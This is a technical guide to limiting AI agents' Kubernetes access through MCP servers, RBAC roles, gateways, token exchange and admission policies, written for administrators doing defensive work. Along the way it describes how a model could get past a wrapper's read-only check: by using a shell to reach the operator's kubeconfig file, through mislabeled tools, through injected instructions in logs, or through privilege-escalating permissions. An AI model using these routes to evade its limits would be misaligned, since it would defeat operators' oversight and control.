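The message includes the identity, verb, resource and namespace, which is everything the operator needs to understand the refusal. The model can report that it lacks permission to patch deployments in "shop" and leave the restart to the operator. If a wrapper replaced the message with "request failed", the model might mistake the refusal for a fault in the cluster.

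The API server checks permissions before it looks for the object. If a model that isn't allowed to read Secrets requests one by name, it gets the same kind of refusal whether or not that Secret exists.

A Role can also grant too few permissions to diagnose a problem. At log level 5 or higher, the API server records RBAC refusals in its own log, where an administrator can see which permission was missing.

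### The built-in `view` role

Kubernetes comes with ready-made ClusterRoles, including `view`, `edit` and `admin`. Administrators often choose `view` for a read-only wrapper, as Red Hat does in its installation instructions for OpenShift. A RoleBinding in the "shop" namespace grants the role's permissions only there, while a ClusterRoleBinding grants them in every namespace.

| Object | `checkout-diagnosis` | `view`, bound in "shop" |
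|---|---|---|
| Pods, logs and events in "shop" | Yes | Yes |
| The deployment "checkout" | Yes | Yes |
| Other deployments in "shop" | No | Yes |
| ConfigMaps | No | Yes |
| Secrets | No | No |
| Roles and role bindings | No | No |
| Nodes | No | No |
| Custom resource types | No | If a package adds them to `view` |

The `view` role excludes Secrets because they can contain service account credentials. Read access to such a credential would let someone use the API with all of that service account's permissions. The `edit` role includes Secrets and also allows running pods as any service account in the namespace.

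The custom types need attention because a package that adds one can also give `view` read access to it. Kubernetes assembles the rules of `view` from other ClusterRoles that carry a particular label. If the shop's database software used this label to add access to its `DatabaseUser` type, a model with `view` could read the passwords in those objects. To remove that access, the administrator would have to change the ClusterRole that carries the label, because Kubernetes overwrites direct edits to the rules of `view`.

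`view` is still a reasonable choice for a model that has to diagnose many different applications, because a custom Role would need constant additions. For "checkout" alone, the custom Role gives the model what it needs and changes only when an administrator edits it.

### When "get" does more than read

The API server derives the verb from the HTTP method, so `get` means only that the client sent a GET request for one object. Such a request reads a pod or deployment, but on some subresources it opens a connection that can carry anything.

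`kubectl exec` used to open its connection with a POST request, for which the server required `create` on `pods/exec`. Kubernetes then moved to the WebSocket protocol, whose connections must begin with a GET request. Kubernetes' *KEP-4006* explains that this unintentionally let users whose roles granted only `get` on `pods/exec` run commands in pods. Kubectl switched to WebSocket by default in version 1.30 for `exec` and in 1.31 for `port-forward`.

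Other clients had used WebSocket before then. Red Hat's *RBAC rule "get *" or "get pods/exec" allows exec into Pods* describes the problem in OpenShift 4.11. Users with a role that granted `get`, `list` and `watch` on all resources could run commands through the web terminal, though an administrator would probably have thought the role was read-only.

Version 1.35 closed the gap by making the API server also require `create` when a client opens a WebSocket connection to `pods/exec`, `pods/attach` or `pods/portforward`. The check is on by default, but in version 1.37 administrators can still turn it off for older clients, according to Kubernetes. The developers plan to make the check permanent in version 1.38, which was still in preparation in late November (Kubernetes, 2026).

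| Subresource | What it does | Verb it requires |
|---|---|---|
| `pods/log` | Returns a container's log | `get` |
| `pods/exec` | Runs a command in a container | `create`, plus `get` over WebSocket |
| `pods/attach` | Connects to a program already running in a container | `create`, plus `get` over WebSocket |
| `pods/portforward` | Opens a network connection to a pod | `create`, plus `get` over WebSocket |
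| `pods/proxy` | Passes an HTTP request to a pod | Depends on the method: `get` for GET, `create` for POST, `delete` for DELETE |
| `nodes/proxy` | Gives access to the kubelet, the agent on each node | Depends on the method, but `get` can be enough to run commands |

On versions before 1.35, or with the check turned off, `get` alone is enough for the three connection types over WebSocket.

Port forwarding deserves the same caution as `exec`. If the shop's database ran in a pod, a forwarded connection would let the model query it directly, and the API server wouldn't check the queries. The effect of a `pods/proxy` request depends on the application that receives it. Many applications only return data in response to GET, but an application can also be written to change data.

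The change in 1.35 doesn't cover `nodes/proxy`. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that `get` on this subresource is not a read-only permission. It lets the holder run commands in every pod on the node, and these requests bypass admission control and the audit log.

Monitoring tools have often had the `nodes/proxy` permission because they needed it to read data from the kubelet. Kubernetes (2026) announced in April that narrower subresources are a permanent part of Kubernetes as of version 1.36. A tool can use `nodes/metrics` and `nodes/stats` for measurements, or `nodes/pods` to list a node's pods. But `nodes/proxy` still works, so upgrading the cluster doesn't make an existing role safer unless an administrator also removes that permission from it.

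### What a read-only role should leave out

A role can contain only `get`, `list` and `watch` and still give access to credentials or running containers. Other permissions don't change any application but let their holder obtain more access. A read-only role for a model should omit the following:

| Permission | What it would allow |
|---|---|
| `get`, `list` or `watch` on secrets | Reading passwords and credentials |
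| Any verb on `pods/exec`, `pods/attach` or `pods/portforward` | Running commands in pods or connecting to them |
| Any verb on `pods/proxy`, `services/proxy` or `nodes/proxy` | Sending requests to applications or to the kubelet |
| `create` on `serviceaccounts/token` | Issuing credentials for service accounts |
| `impersonate` on users, groups or service accounts | Acting as another identity |
| `bind` or `escalate` on roles | Granting permissions that the holder lacks |
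| Creating or changing pods, or objects that start pods | Using the namespace's Secrets and service accounts |

Leaving out all verbs on the connection subresources, rather than just `create`, keeps the role safe on older clusters too.

The Kubernetes guide warns about several other permissions that a diagnostic role would hardly need, such as approving certificate requests and changing the webhooks that inspect new objects. It also warns about permission to patch a namespace, because some security policies depend on the namespace's labels and changing a label can loosen the policy.

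The wildcard `*` makes these permissions hard to control. In a rule's list of resources, it covers every type in the API groups the rule names, including subresources and any types added later. A rule that grants `get` on `*` in the core group therefore covers secrets, `pods/exec` and `nodes/proxy`. Listing the resources by name takes a few more lines, but lets an administrator see what the role allows.

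### What RBAC cannot express

RBAC knows who sent a request, which verb it uses and which object it names. Many sensible limits depend on something else.

| Intended limit | Why RBAC can't enforce it |
|---|---|
| Restart "checkout" but never change its software | Both are patches to the same deployment |
| Read only pods that carry the label "checkout" | Rules match types and exact names, not labels |
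| Read a pod's description without its environment variables | `get` returns the whole object |
| Read only the last 100 lines of a log | The permission covers the whole log |
| Delete at most one pod an hour | RBAC decides each request separately and keeps no count |
| Allow access until Friday | Bindings have no end date |

Admission policies can enforce the first of these limits. For the last one, a short-lived token can end the access even though the binding remains.

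Labels are a partial exception. Since version 1.34, the API server has had a stable feature that passes the labels in a list request to authorization webhooks, which are outside programs it can call for a decision. A webhook could allow the model to list pods only when the request is limited to those labelled "checkout". RBAC rules can't refer to labels.

The API server has no general way to mask fields in the objects it returns. If someone writes a password directly into the settings of the "checkout" deployment, a model that is allowed to read the deployment can read the password. The administrator can move the password to a Secret, so that the deployment contains only the Secret's name. Otherwise, the wrapper has to mask the password.

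Restricting rules by object name also has limits. A rule can't restrict `create` by name, because a new object's name may not be available when the server authorizes the request. It can't restrict `deletecollection` by name either. For `list` and `watch`, a rule with a name works only if the request specifies exactly that name, so an ordinary `kubectl get deployments` fails.

A resource quota can limit how many objects a namespace contains, which helps against a model that creates pods in a loop, but it doesn't limit how often the model deletes or changes objects.

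### Why creating pods gives access to Secrets

A pod's description can name Secrets in the same namespace, which Kubernetes makes available to the pod's containers as files or environment variables. When someone creates a pod, the API server checks whether they may create pods in that namespace, but not whether they may read the Secrets the pod uses. The kubelet fetches those Secrets with its own permissions.

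A role that allows creating pods gives access to every Secret in the namespace, even if the role leaves out `secrets`. Whoever writes a pod's description can have the pod load any of those Secrets, and also chooses the software that reads them.

A pod can run as any service account in its namespace and normally receives a token for that account. If one of those accounts can manage the whole cluster, anyone who can create pods in the namespace can gain that power. The Kubernetes project therefore advises administrators to treat boundaries inside a namespace as weak and to put resources that need different levels of trust in separate namespaces.

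Pod security standards restrict what pods may do on a node. They can stop a pod from taking over that node, but even the strictest standard lets a pod use its namespace's Secrets.

Permission to create deployments, jobs or any other type that starts pods has the same effect, because a controller then creates the pods with its own permissions. A flaw in a controller can extend this access to other namespaces. Last Week in Kubernetes Development's *Week Ending September 27, 2026* (2026) reports such a flaw in the controller for StatefulSets, which manage pods that need stable names and storage. Someone who could write StatefulSets and their revision records in one namespace could get a pod created in another. The September patch releases fixed the flaw.

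This matters for the restart of "checkout". The administrator could allow it by adding one rule to the Role:

```yaml
- apiGroups: ["apps"]
  resources: ["deployments"]
  resourceNames: ["checkout"]
  verbs: ["patch"]
```

The rule covers only one verb on one deployment, but a patch can rewrite the deployment's pod template, including its software, its service account and the Secrets it uses. Without an admission policy that limits the patch to the restart annotation, the rule indirectly gives the model access to every Secret in "shop".

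Alternatively, permission to delete pods lets the model restart "checkout" without letting it change what runs. Because pod names are unpredictable, the rule has to cover all pods in "shop", so the model could also interrupt other applications there. This is a better choice if "checkout" has its own namespace.

The administrator can also leave the Role unchanged. The model then proposes the restart, and the operator runs `kubectl rollout restart` with their own credential.

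## Remote servers and gateways: whose identity reaches the cluster

RBAC authorizes each request based on the identity that sends it, so the model is limited by the permissions of whichever identity the wrapper presents. A wrapper on the operator's computer normally presents the operator's identity. A shared server may present its own identity or the user's.

### Local and remote wrappers

The application that hosts the model usually starts a local wrapper as a separate process on the same computer. This takes little setup, but the operator's kubeconfig file is then on the same computer as the agent. If the agent also has a shell or a tool for reading files, it may be able to use the credential in that file without going through the wrapper.

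A remote wrapper runs on another machine, often in the cluster, and the application connects to it over the network. The operator's computer therefore doesn't need a kubeconfig file for the model's work, and the agent's other tools can't read the server's credential.

The user still has to sign in, and the application stores the resulting token and attaches it to each request. The model normally never sees this token, but it is on the user's computer. If the cluster accepts the same token, a shell tool could still get a credential for the cluster. If the server has to obtain a different token for the cluster, the stored one works only at the server.

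Sharing a remote server also means that a mistake in its settings affects everyone who uses it, instead of one person as with a local wrapper.

### One shared service account

Suppose two engineers at the shop use the same remote server. Ana has only the permissions granted by the Role `checkout-diagnosis`, and Ben administers the whole cluster. Each asks a model to restart "checkout".

In the simplest arrangement, the MCP server uses one service account for all users. The API server receives only that account's identity, so it applies the same permissions to everyone's requests. Red Hat's instructions for OpenShift 4.22 include one installation command that gives the account the `view` role and another that gives it `cluster-admin`.

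If the server acted with its own `cluster-admin` account, Ana's model could restart or delete any deployment in the cluster, even though the API server would refuse the same request from Ana. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Giving the server the `view` role instead would prevent these changes, but Ana's model could still read logs in every namespace, while Ana can read them only in "shop".

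For Ben, by contrast, a shared account with `view` stops the model from changing anything, even though he can make changes himself. A narrow shared account therefore suits a server that only diagnoses faults, provided every user may see everything the account can read.

The cluster's audit log records both engineers' requests under the service account's name. To find out who asked for a change, an administrator has to match the time of the request against the logs of the wrapper or the sign-in system.

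### The user's token passed through

The MCP server can instead forward each user's token to the API server. RBAC then applies to Ana and Ben separately, so the API server rejects Ana's restart and allows Ben's. Neither gains extra permissions through the agent, and the audit log contains their own usernames.

However, pass-through doesn't give the model fewer permissions than its user. A malicious instruction in a log could make Ben's model do anything that both Ben's permissions and the available tools allow. RBAC can't distinguish Ben's requests from the model's, so to limit the model, Ben could sign in to the agent with a second account that has fewer permissions, or an administrator could restrict the tools.

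A token normally names its audience, the service that should accept it, so that a service that receives it can't reuse it elsewhere. A forwarded token that works at both the MCP server and the cluster lacks this protection. The June 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol forbids servers from passing a client's token to another service and requires a separate token for that step.

### A token exchanged for another

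Token exchange provides the separate token. It involves the identity provider, the service where users sign in and which issues their tokens:

1. Ana signs in and receives a token whose audience is the MCP server.
2. The MCP server sends this token to the identity provider, along with a credential that proves the server's own identity.
3. The identity provider checks both and issues a new token, which still names Ana but has the cluster as its audience.
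4. The MCP server presents the new token to the API server.

RBAC and the audit log then work as they do with pass-through, but the token on Ana's computer can't be used to access the cluster.

| Identity the API server receives | Whose RBAC applies | Name in the audit log | Can Ana gain powers through the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | The account's | The account's | Yes, if the account has permissions that Ana lacks |
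| User's token, passed through | Ana's | Ana's | No |
| User's token, exchanged | Ana's, if the new token still names Ana | Ana's, under the same condition | No, under the same condition |

The condition in the last row depends on the identity provider's settings. An exchange that returned a token for a general "agent" user would create a shared account again. An exchange could also give Ana's model fewer rights than Ana, but only if the new token carried a different username or different groups for the cluster to read, because RBAC ignores other labels, such as a scope called "read-only".

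An MCP server can also keep its own credential and impersonate Ana at the API server, but a flaw in the MCP server could then let someone act as any user it is allowed to impersonate. Red Hat presents token exchange as a way to avoid this on OpenShift. In that design, one MCP server on a central management cluster can reach many other clusters without a kubeconfig file for each.

### How OpenShift's gateway handles a request

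According to Red Hat, the MCP gateway in front of its OpenShift server can combine the tools of several MCP servers behind one address, and it controls access to both the servers and their tools. The OKD documentation lists two supported identity providers, Keycloak and Microsoft's Entra ID.

When Ana's application first contacts the gateway without a token, the gateway responds with status 401 and an address where the application can learn which identity provider to use. Ana signs in with that provider, and the application receives a token. The gateway checks that the token comes from the expected provider and that Ana may use the requested tool, then forwards the call to the MCP server.

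By default, the MCP server passes Ana's token through to the API server. This works only if administrators have configured the cluster to trust the same identity provider. If the cluster rejects the token because it has the wrong audience, an administrator can add a `[token_exchange]` block to the MCP server's settings. `cluster_auth_mode` is still set to `passthrough` in that case, so its value alone doesn't show whether the cluster receives the original token.

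The server needs its own credential for the exchange, either a shared secret or a certificate. OKD's Keycloak example puts the secret in the server's configuration file, which comes from a ConfigMap. A ConfigMap is a poor place for the secret because the `view` role can read ConfigMaps, and the example gives users `view` across the whole cluster. The documentation also allows sensitive settings to go in a Secret, which anyone who has only `view` can't read.

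Ana doesn't need the cluster-wide role in that example. A RoleBinding in "shop" can grant `checkout-diagnosis` to Ana's username, which consists of the identity provider's address, a `#` and a name. The binding applies to everything Ana does, including with kubectl.

Optional toolsets can bring in another system with its own login. The service mesh toolset sends requests to Kiali, the network management program. OKD's documentation is contradictory about whose token these requests carry, with one passage describing the caller's token and another the server's configured token. If they carry the server's token, the model might show Ana network data that Kiali would withhold if Ana asked it directly. An administrator can check by having two users with different permissions ask for the same data.

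### Tool names as roles in the token

The gateway's tool check uses a list inside the user's token. An administrator assigns roles to users at the identity provider, and each role has the name of a tool. Ana's token might contain this:

```json
{
  "resource_access": {
    "mcp-ns/openshift-mcp-server": {
      "roles": ["pods_list_in_namespace", "pods_log", "events_list"]
    }
  }
}
```

Each of these roles permits a tool on one MCP server, and the same token can contain a separate list of roles for every server behind the gateway. They are unrelated to the Roles in RBAC.

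For each call, the gateway's policy reads the server and tool names from the request. It looks up the server in the token and allows the call if the tool is on that server's list. If the token has no entry for the server, the policy uses an empty list and refuses the call. Because the check is an allow-list, a tool added in a new release stays blocked until someone assigns its role.

The names have to match exactly, but the namespaces in OKD's samples differ. The sample token uses `mcp-ns`, while the sample registration of the server is in `openshift-mcp-server`. OKD notes that the two should match, so anyone who copied both unchanged should expect the gateway to refuse every call. The gateway can also add a prefix, such as `openshift_`, to the tool names it shows the application, and the role names in the sample lack this prefix. An administrator should test one permitted tool and one forbidden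 tool before giving users access.

The policy doesn't examine a tool's parameters. A role for `pods_log` covers logs in every namespace, and a role for `resources_get` covers every type of object. RBAC has to supply those limits. For Ana's restart, the two checks could combine as follows:

| Ana's token lists `resources_create_or_update` | RBAC lets Ana patch "checkout" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The gateway refuses the call |
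| No | Yes | The gateway refuses the call, but Ana can restart "checkout" with kubectl |
| Yes | No | The API server refuses the patch |
| Yes | Yes | The restart goes ahead, unless the server's settings or an admission rule block it |

The second row is useful for Ben, who needs write access but may not want a model to have it. Ben's token can list only read-only tools without changing Ben's RBAC permissions.

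The tool check applies only to calls that pass through the gateway. In Red Hat's 4.22 instructions, the administrator connects the application directly to the MCP server and installs the gateway afterwards. In OKD's newer instructions, the application connects to the gateway from the start. An administrator who followed the older order should point every application to the gateway and close the direct route. The gateway doesn't replace RBAC, because it limits only what users do through MCP.

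### What the logs record

The marker that OpenShift's MCP server adds to its requests goes in the user-agent field, where a program normally gives its name and version. With pass-through, an audit entry for Ana's refused restart might contain these fields (the marker's text is invented):

```json
{
  "verb": "patch",
  "user": { "username": "https://login.example.com#ana" },
  "userAgent": "example-mcp-server",
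  "objectRef": {
    "resource": "deployments",
    "namespace": "shop",
    "name": "checkout"
  },
  "responseStatus": { "code": 403 }
}
```

The username identifies the person whose permissions applied, and the marker distinguishes the MCP server's requests from those Ana typed. Both are needed, since with a shared account the marker would still show that a request came from the server, but not that it was made for Ana.

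The program that sends a request fills in the user-agent field, so the marker is useful for searching but doesn't prove who acted. An agent that ran kubectl in a shell would leave kubectl's ordinary user agent, and the entry would look as if a person had run the command.

An administrator can find the gateway's refusals in the logs of Authorino, the component that applies the gateway's policies. The MCP server also publishes counts of calls and errors for each tool. An administrator could see a sudden rise in deletions from these counts, but OKD lists no user label for them, so identifying the person responsible would require the other logs.

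### Withdrawing access in an emergency

OKD lists several ways to stop an agent, and they differ in speed and in how many people they affect.

- Removing Ana's RoleBinding stops Ana's model at the API server, but it also stops Ana from using those permissions with kubectl.
- Deleting the server's registration at the gateway removes its tools for everyone who connects that way.
- Changing the MCP server's settings, for example to disable a tool, affects all its users.
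- Uninstalling the MCP server ends all access through it.

A saved change to the settings takes effect only after someone sends the running server a reload signal, or restarts it for settings that it can't reload. If the new configuration is invalid, the reload fails and the server stops. After a successful reload, the server logs the settings it is using, so the administrator can confirm the change.

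Removing a tool role from Ana at the identity provider is more precise, but the gateway reads roles from the token, and a token issued earlier still includes the removed role. The change takes effect when Ana's application gets a new token, so short token lifetimes matter.

### Support status on OpenShift

According to Red Hat's *Release notes*, OpenShift 4.22 introduced the MCP server as a Technology Preview, which Red Hat doesn't recommend for production.

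Red Hat (2026) announced the general availability of OpenShift 5 in November, and CBINEWS's *红帽OpenShift 5* (2026) lists support for MCP servers among its new features. The status of Red Hat's own MCP server is less clear. OKD's 5.0 documentation has dropped the server's preview notice but doesn't describe the server as generally available. The component that now installs and updates the server is still a Technology Preview and needs an early release of another product, OpenShift AI, so a company that wants full production support should ask Red Hat about each component separately.

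The gateway belongs to a different product, Red Hat Connectivity Link. According to Red Hat, version 1.4 included it as a Technology Preview. Lawton (2026) reported in November that version 1.5 moves it out of Technology Preview, in *How to inspect, test, and debug MCP servers in Red Hat OpenShift*.

### Google's remote server for GKE

Google runs the MCP server for Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), so customers install nothing in their clusters. The caller signs in with a Google Cloud identity, and the server acts with that identity's permissions. Callers don't share an account that would let one user gain another's permissions.

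An MCP tool call needs two kinds of permission from Google Cloud's Identity and Access Management (IAM). The first, `mcp.tools.call`, allows the caller to use MCP tools, and Google includes it in a role named MCP Tool User. The second covers the operation itself, such as reading a cluster's objects, and without it the caller gets no data from the cluster. Someone who has only the second can still use kubectl. A company can therefore withhold `mcp.tools.call` to keep agents from reaching a cluster through the MCP server, and its engineers keep their kubectl access.

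Inside the cluster, GKE allows a request if either RBAC or IAM permits it. If Ana had an IAM role that allowed changes to every deployment in the project, the narrow Role in "shop" wouldn't limit Ana's model. An administrator has to review both systems to know what the model can do.

Google recommends a separate identity for agents. This gives the agent its own permissions and its own name in the audit logs, but people who share one agent identity would again be hard to tell apart. GKE's audit logs record changes by default, but an administrator has to turn on Data Access logs to record reads, which make up most of a diagnostic agent's requests.

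### Amazon's local and hosted servers for EKS

Users run the AWS Labs server themselves, normally on their own computers. It uses the AWS credentials on that machine, much as other local wrappers use a kubeconfig file. If a company ran it centrally with one AWS role, everyone using the server would share that role.

With Amazon's hosted server, a proxy on the user's computer signs each request with the user's AWS credentials. The server runs at Amazon, but the credentials stay on the user's computer, where a shell tool might reach them.

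An identity in AWS's own IAM system must be given access to a cluster separately. An administrator does this with an access entry, which links the identity to a Kubernetes username or groups. The entry can also attach a ready-made set of permissions, such as the read-only `AmazonEKSViewPolicy`, and limit them to "shop". If Ana has only those read permissions, the API server refuses her restart whichever of the two MCP servers sent it.

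CloudTrail, the AWS activity log, records requests to AWS services, including calls to the hosted MCP server. Requests for Kubernetes objects appear in the cluster's audit log, which EKS keeps for customers only after an administrator turns it on.

### Policies that permit only read-only tools

The three hosted or gateway-based designs let an administrator centrally limit users to read-only tools, but the AWS Labs program doesn't, because whoever starts it chooses its options.

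| Server | How an administrator permits only read-only tools |
|---|---|
| OpenShift's server behind the gateway | Assign only the roles of reading tools, or set `read_only = true` for all users |
| Google's GKE server | Add an IAM deny policy for tools that Google doesn't mark as read-only |
| Amazon's hosted EKS server | Grant `eks-mcp:CallReadOnlyTool` and withhold `eks-mcp:CallPrivilegedTool` |
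| AWS Labs' local EKS server | No policy for tools; restrict the AWS identity and its access entry |

On OpenShift, an administrator who relies on `read_only` should set it explicitly. Red Hat's announcement describes the server as read-only by default, but OKD's instructions for the service mesh toolset give the default as `true` and also treat an unset value as allowing writes.

Google's deny policy tests an attribute of each tool, `tool.isReadOnly`, and overrides any role that would allow the call. It applies even if a user connects to Google's general address instead of the one for read-only tools. Amazon's hosted server also needs the permission `eks-mcp:InvokeMcp`, which lets an application connect and list the tools. The part of an IAM policy that permits reading is short:

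```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": ["eks-mcp:InvokeMcp", "eks-mcp:CallReadOnlyTool"],
  "Resource": "*"
}
```

IAM permissions add up unless a policy denies them, so this statement restricts Ana only if no other policy grants `eks-mcp:CallPrivilegedTool`.

Google and Amazon classify their own tools, so a new read-only tool can become available without the customer doing anything. On OpenShift, the administrator must add each tool by name, which takes more work but gives someone a chance to consider what the tool returns.

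## Why a wrapper's restriction is weaker than RBAC

The shop's operator can stop a model from deleting "checkout" in two places. If the wrapper is in read-only mode, the wrapper refuses the call. If the credential's RBAC role lacks `delete`, the API server refuses the request. On an ordinary day the result is the same, but the RBAC role is the stronger limit. The argument for this has four premises:

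1. A check applies only to requests that pass through it.
2. The wrapper is often not the only route to the cluster, because other programs can use the same credential.
3. The wrapper checks a tool's name, a label or the text of a command, while the API server checks the request it is about to carry out.
4. If the wrapper's check fails, the model can do everything that the wrapper's credential permits.

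Unlike a limit in RBAC, a limit in the wrapper therefore holds only while the wrapper works correctly and the model has no other way to reach the cluster. There are good objections to each premise, and some show that a wrapper can do things RBAC can't.

### How far a wrapper's setting reaches

Setting `read_only = true` in kubernetes-mcp-server changes which tools that one program offers, but doesn't change the cluster or the credential. If the operator adds a second wrapper that reads the same kubeconfig file, that wrapper starts with its own defaults, which may allow writes.

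RBAC is, in principle, limited in the same way. The API server can check only the requests it receives, and someone who logs in to a node or opens the cluster's database directly bypasses it. But kubectl, dashboards and all the wrappers in this comparison reach the cluster's objects through the API server, so a single Role covers them all. There are few ways around the API server, and administrators have to guard them whether or not anyone connects a model.

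### Other programs with the same credential

On an engineer's laptop, the kubeconfig file usually sits in its default folder, where kubectl, editor extensions, scripts and wrappers all look for it. An agent that has a shell as well as an MCP server can therefore reach the cluster through either one, but the server's read-only mode restricts only requests made through the server. Even without an attack, if the server has no restart tool, a model asked to restart something may use the shell to run the kubectl command it learned in training.

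The current README for Microsoft's AKS server, *AKS-MCP*, calls the `--access-level` setting a guardrail that reduces accidental damage when an assistant misreads a request. It states that neither this setting nor the local client is an authorization boundary, because whoever controls the client or the server can normally run the same commands under the same identity without the server. Microsoft therefore tells users to let someone call the server only if they would trust that person with the credential itself.

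The server also rejects certain Azure commands that print credentials. But in the same README, Microsoft describes this list of forbidden commands as a way to reduce accidental exposure, and notes that it doesn't cover kubectl or Helm.

A separate credential for the wrapper solves only part of the problem, because RBAC limits what each credential can do but can't control which one a program uses. Suppose an operator follows Red Hat's guide, gives the wrapper a kubeconfig file with a read-only token, and restricts the file's permissions so that other users of the computer can't open it. The operator's own kubeconfig file, with administrator rights, is still on the same computer, and an agent running under the operator's account can read both. An agent with a shell should therefore run in a container, under another user account or on another machine, where the read-only credential is the only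 one it can reach.

### When a remote wrapper is the only holder

The best objection to the argument so far is that the model can't bypass the wrapper's check if the credential exists only inside a remote wrapper. Microsoft (2025) described such an arrangement for its AKS server that October. The server ran centrally with its own managed identity (one that Azure maintains, so nobody has to store a password), and a company could collect the logs of all tool calls in one place. Microsoft added that this wasn't necessarily the best way to run MCP servers and that a local installation could be simpler for one person.

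The objection succeeds as far as it goes. With a single holder, the wrapper's settings apply to all of the model's requests, and the operator's laptop contains nothing that another tool could misuse. But the arrangement has to meet several conditions:

- Nobody else can obtain the identity. If the wrapper runs as a service account in the cluster, anyone who can create pods in its namespace can run a pod with the same account, so the wrapper needs a namespace of its own.
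- The users have no stronger credentials on their computers. Engineers who also work with kubectl usually do.
- The wrapper can tell its callers apart. Otherwise everyone who can reach it has the same powers.

Microsoft's server doesn't meet the last condition, because it doesn't authorize individual callers. According to the README, Microsoft now supports the server only as a local process that the user's own application starts, and users should not expose it through a network service, proxy or gateway. Microsoft's product documentation still describes the remote mode as the best choice for production. Administrators should follow the README, which describes removing the remote transports from the program.

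A wrapper that meets all these conditions still has to interpret each call correctly and contain no serious faults, and keeping the credential in one place doesn't help with either.

### A description of the request and the request itself

A wrapper decides whether to allow an action before it has built the request, so it has to predict what will happen in the cluster from a tool name, some parameters or a line of text. The API server checks the HTTP request itself, which it then carries out if the request is allowed.

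Kubernetes MCP Server documents a `read_only` setting that relies on each tool's `readOnlyHint` label. If a developer added a tool that evicts pods and labeled it read-only by mistake, read-only mode would offer the tool and the wrapper would allow calls to it. Kubernetes would still reject the request from an identity with the Role `checkout-diagnosis`, because that identity doesn't have the required permission, the verb `create` on `pods/eviction`.

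| What the decision rests on | Who writes it | What can make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name in a list | The wrapper's developers or the administrator | A new or renamed tool |
| Tool annotation | The wrapper's developers | A wrong or missing label |
| Text of a command | The model | The wrapper reads the text differently from kubectl |
| Verb, resource, namespace and name | The API server derives them from the request | A resource whose verb doesn't describe its effect |

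The last row has an exception. On some subresources, a `get` request opens a connection instead of reading an object, so even the API server's description can mislead an administrator. But these exceptions are few and documented, and a role can leave them out.

One command can also produce several requests. `kubectl rollout status` reads the deployment and then watches it, and the API server checks each request separately. A wrapper that approves the command approves every request kubectl sends to carry it out, including any that a later version of kubectl adds.

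### Masked fields and checked arguments

A wrapper can also enforce some limits that RBAC has no rules for, because it can inspect all the arguments before a request is created and the whole reply afterwards. It can redact a password in an object, cap a log at 100 lines or block a command that scales a deployment to zero.

The objection is right for reads. Admission control doesn't apply to them and RBAC can't hide part of an object, so masking has to happen between the API server and the model. mcp-server-kubernetes masks Secrets by default, but setting the environment variable `MASK_SECRETS=false` turns masking off, according to a copy of the server's README on Glama. Whoever starts the server controls that variable.

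Masking is most useful when the model needs only part of an object. To diagnose "checkout", the model needs the deployment's memory limits and health checks, and a wrapper could hide any passwords in the same object. The model doesn't need the shop's Secrets at all, so the administrator can withhold them with RBAC instead of relying on masking.

For writes, the cluster can check arguments as well as a wrapper can. One of the three configurable admission controllers that Kubernetes lists, `ValidatingAdmissionPolicy`, lets an administrator store short expressions in the cluster, and the API server tests each change against them without calling an outside program. If the shop wants the model to restart "checkout" but not to change what it runs, the administrator could grant `patch` on that deployment and add this policy:

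```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: support-agent-restart-only
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: ["apps"]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["UPDATE"]
      resources: ["deployments"]
  matchConditions:
  - name: from-support-agent
    expression: "request.userInfo.username == 'system:serviceaccount:shop:support-agent'"
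  validations:
  - expression: "object.spec.template.spec == oldObject.spec.template.spec"
    message: "This account may not change what the pods run."
  - expression: "object.spec.replicas == oldObject.spec.replicas"
    message: "This account may not change the number of copies."
```

The policy applies only to changes that `support-agent` makes to deployments. It compares the new version of the object with the old one and rejects the change if the pods' specification or the number of copies differs. The annotation that triggers a restart lies outside the pods' specification, so the policy allows restarts. `support-agent` can still change a few lesser settings, such as the deployment's update strategy, unless the administrator adds an expression to block each one. The policy takes effect only when a second object, a binding, is in place.

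An RBAC restriction covers every request from the account it applies to, including one that a wrapper builds incorrectly, while the same restriction in a wrapper covers only the calls that go through that wrapper.

### What a fault in the wrapper exposes

A wrapper's check can fail because an administrator misspells a setting, a developer mislabels a tool, or the program parses an unusual command incorrectly. The wrapper then sends the request with its usual credential, and the API server cannot detect that the wrapper should have refused it. NVD's *CVE-2026-46519 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, records that mcp-server-kubernetes did not enforce its restriction modes as documented before version 3.6.0.

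When a wrapper's check fails, the damage depends on the credential. With `cluster-admin`, the model could delete any object in the cluster. With `checkout-diagnosis`, it could only read the "checkout" deployment and the pods, events and logs in "shop", which it was already allowed to read. The Kubernetes documentation recommends minimal permissions in general for this reason, since excessive access turns mistakes into security incidents.

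Wrappers also change more often than clusters do. The configuration in Red Hat's guide starts the server with `kubernetes-mcp-server@latest`, which selects the newest release. The code that enforces read-only mode can therefore change from one week to the next without the administrator choosing to update it, while an RBAC role stays the same across releases. Pinning a version prevents this, but the administrator then has to update the version to get security fixes.

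The case for RBAC rests on its single implementation, which every Kubernetes user depends on and administrators have to patch anyway. Each wrapper has its own filter, and a small project may have only a handful of people to review it. The API server has faults too, such as the gap in its `pods/exec` check that version 1.35 closed.

A forgotten setting also tends to leave too little access under RBAC but too much under a wrapper. The API server denies requests by default, according to the Kubernetes documentation, so an administrator who forgets an RBAC rule gets a 403 error and notices. If a wrapper starts with full control and the administrator forgets to restrict it, the model works normally and can delete resources.

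Network limits reduce the damage further. Stacklok recommends letting its server connect only to the Kubernetes API, so that a compromised server would have trouble sending data anywhere else.

### When RBAC is too broad

Many organizations have never tightened their roles. Red Hat's *5 Kubernetes RBAC mistakes you must avoid* warned that companies might be exposed by their RBAC setup without knowing it. If the wrapper's credential has the `cluster-admin` role, RBAC permits everything, and the read-only setting, though weaker than RBAC, is the only limit on the model.

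Many clusters give the model a broad role, which is a good reason to turn on the wrapper's restriction today, but doesn't make that restriction any stronger. If a fault in the wrapper lets a write request through, RBAC won't block it when the role allows it.

The fix also takes less work than the objection implies. Before it connects a model, the shop needs only one new service account with one narrow role. It doesn't have to repair every role in the cluster or change anyone else's permissions.

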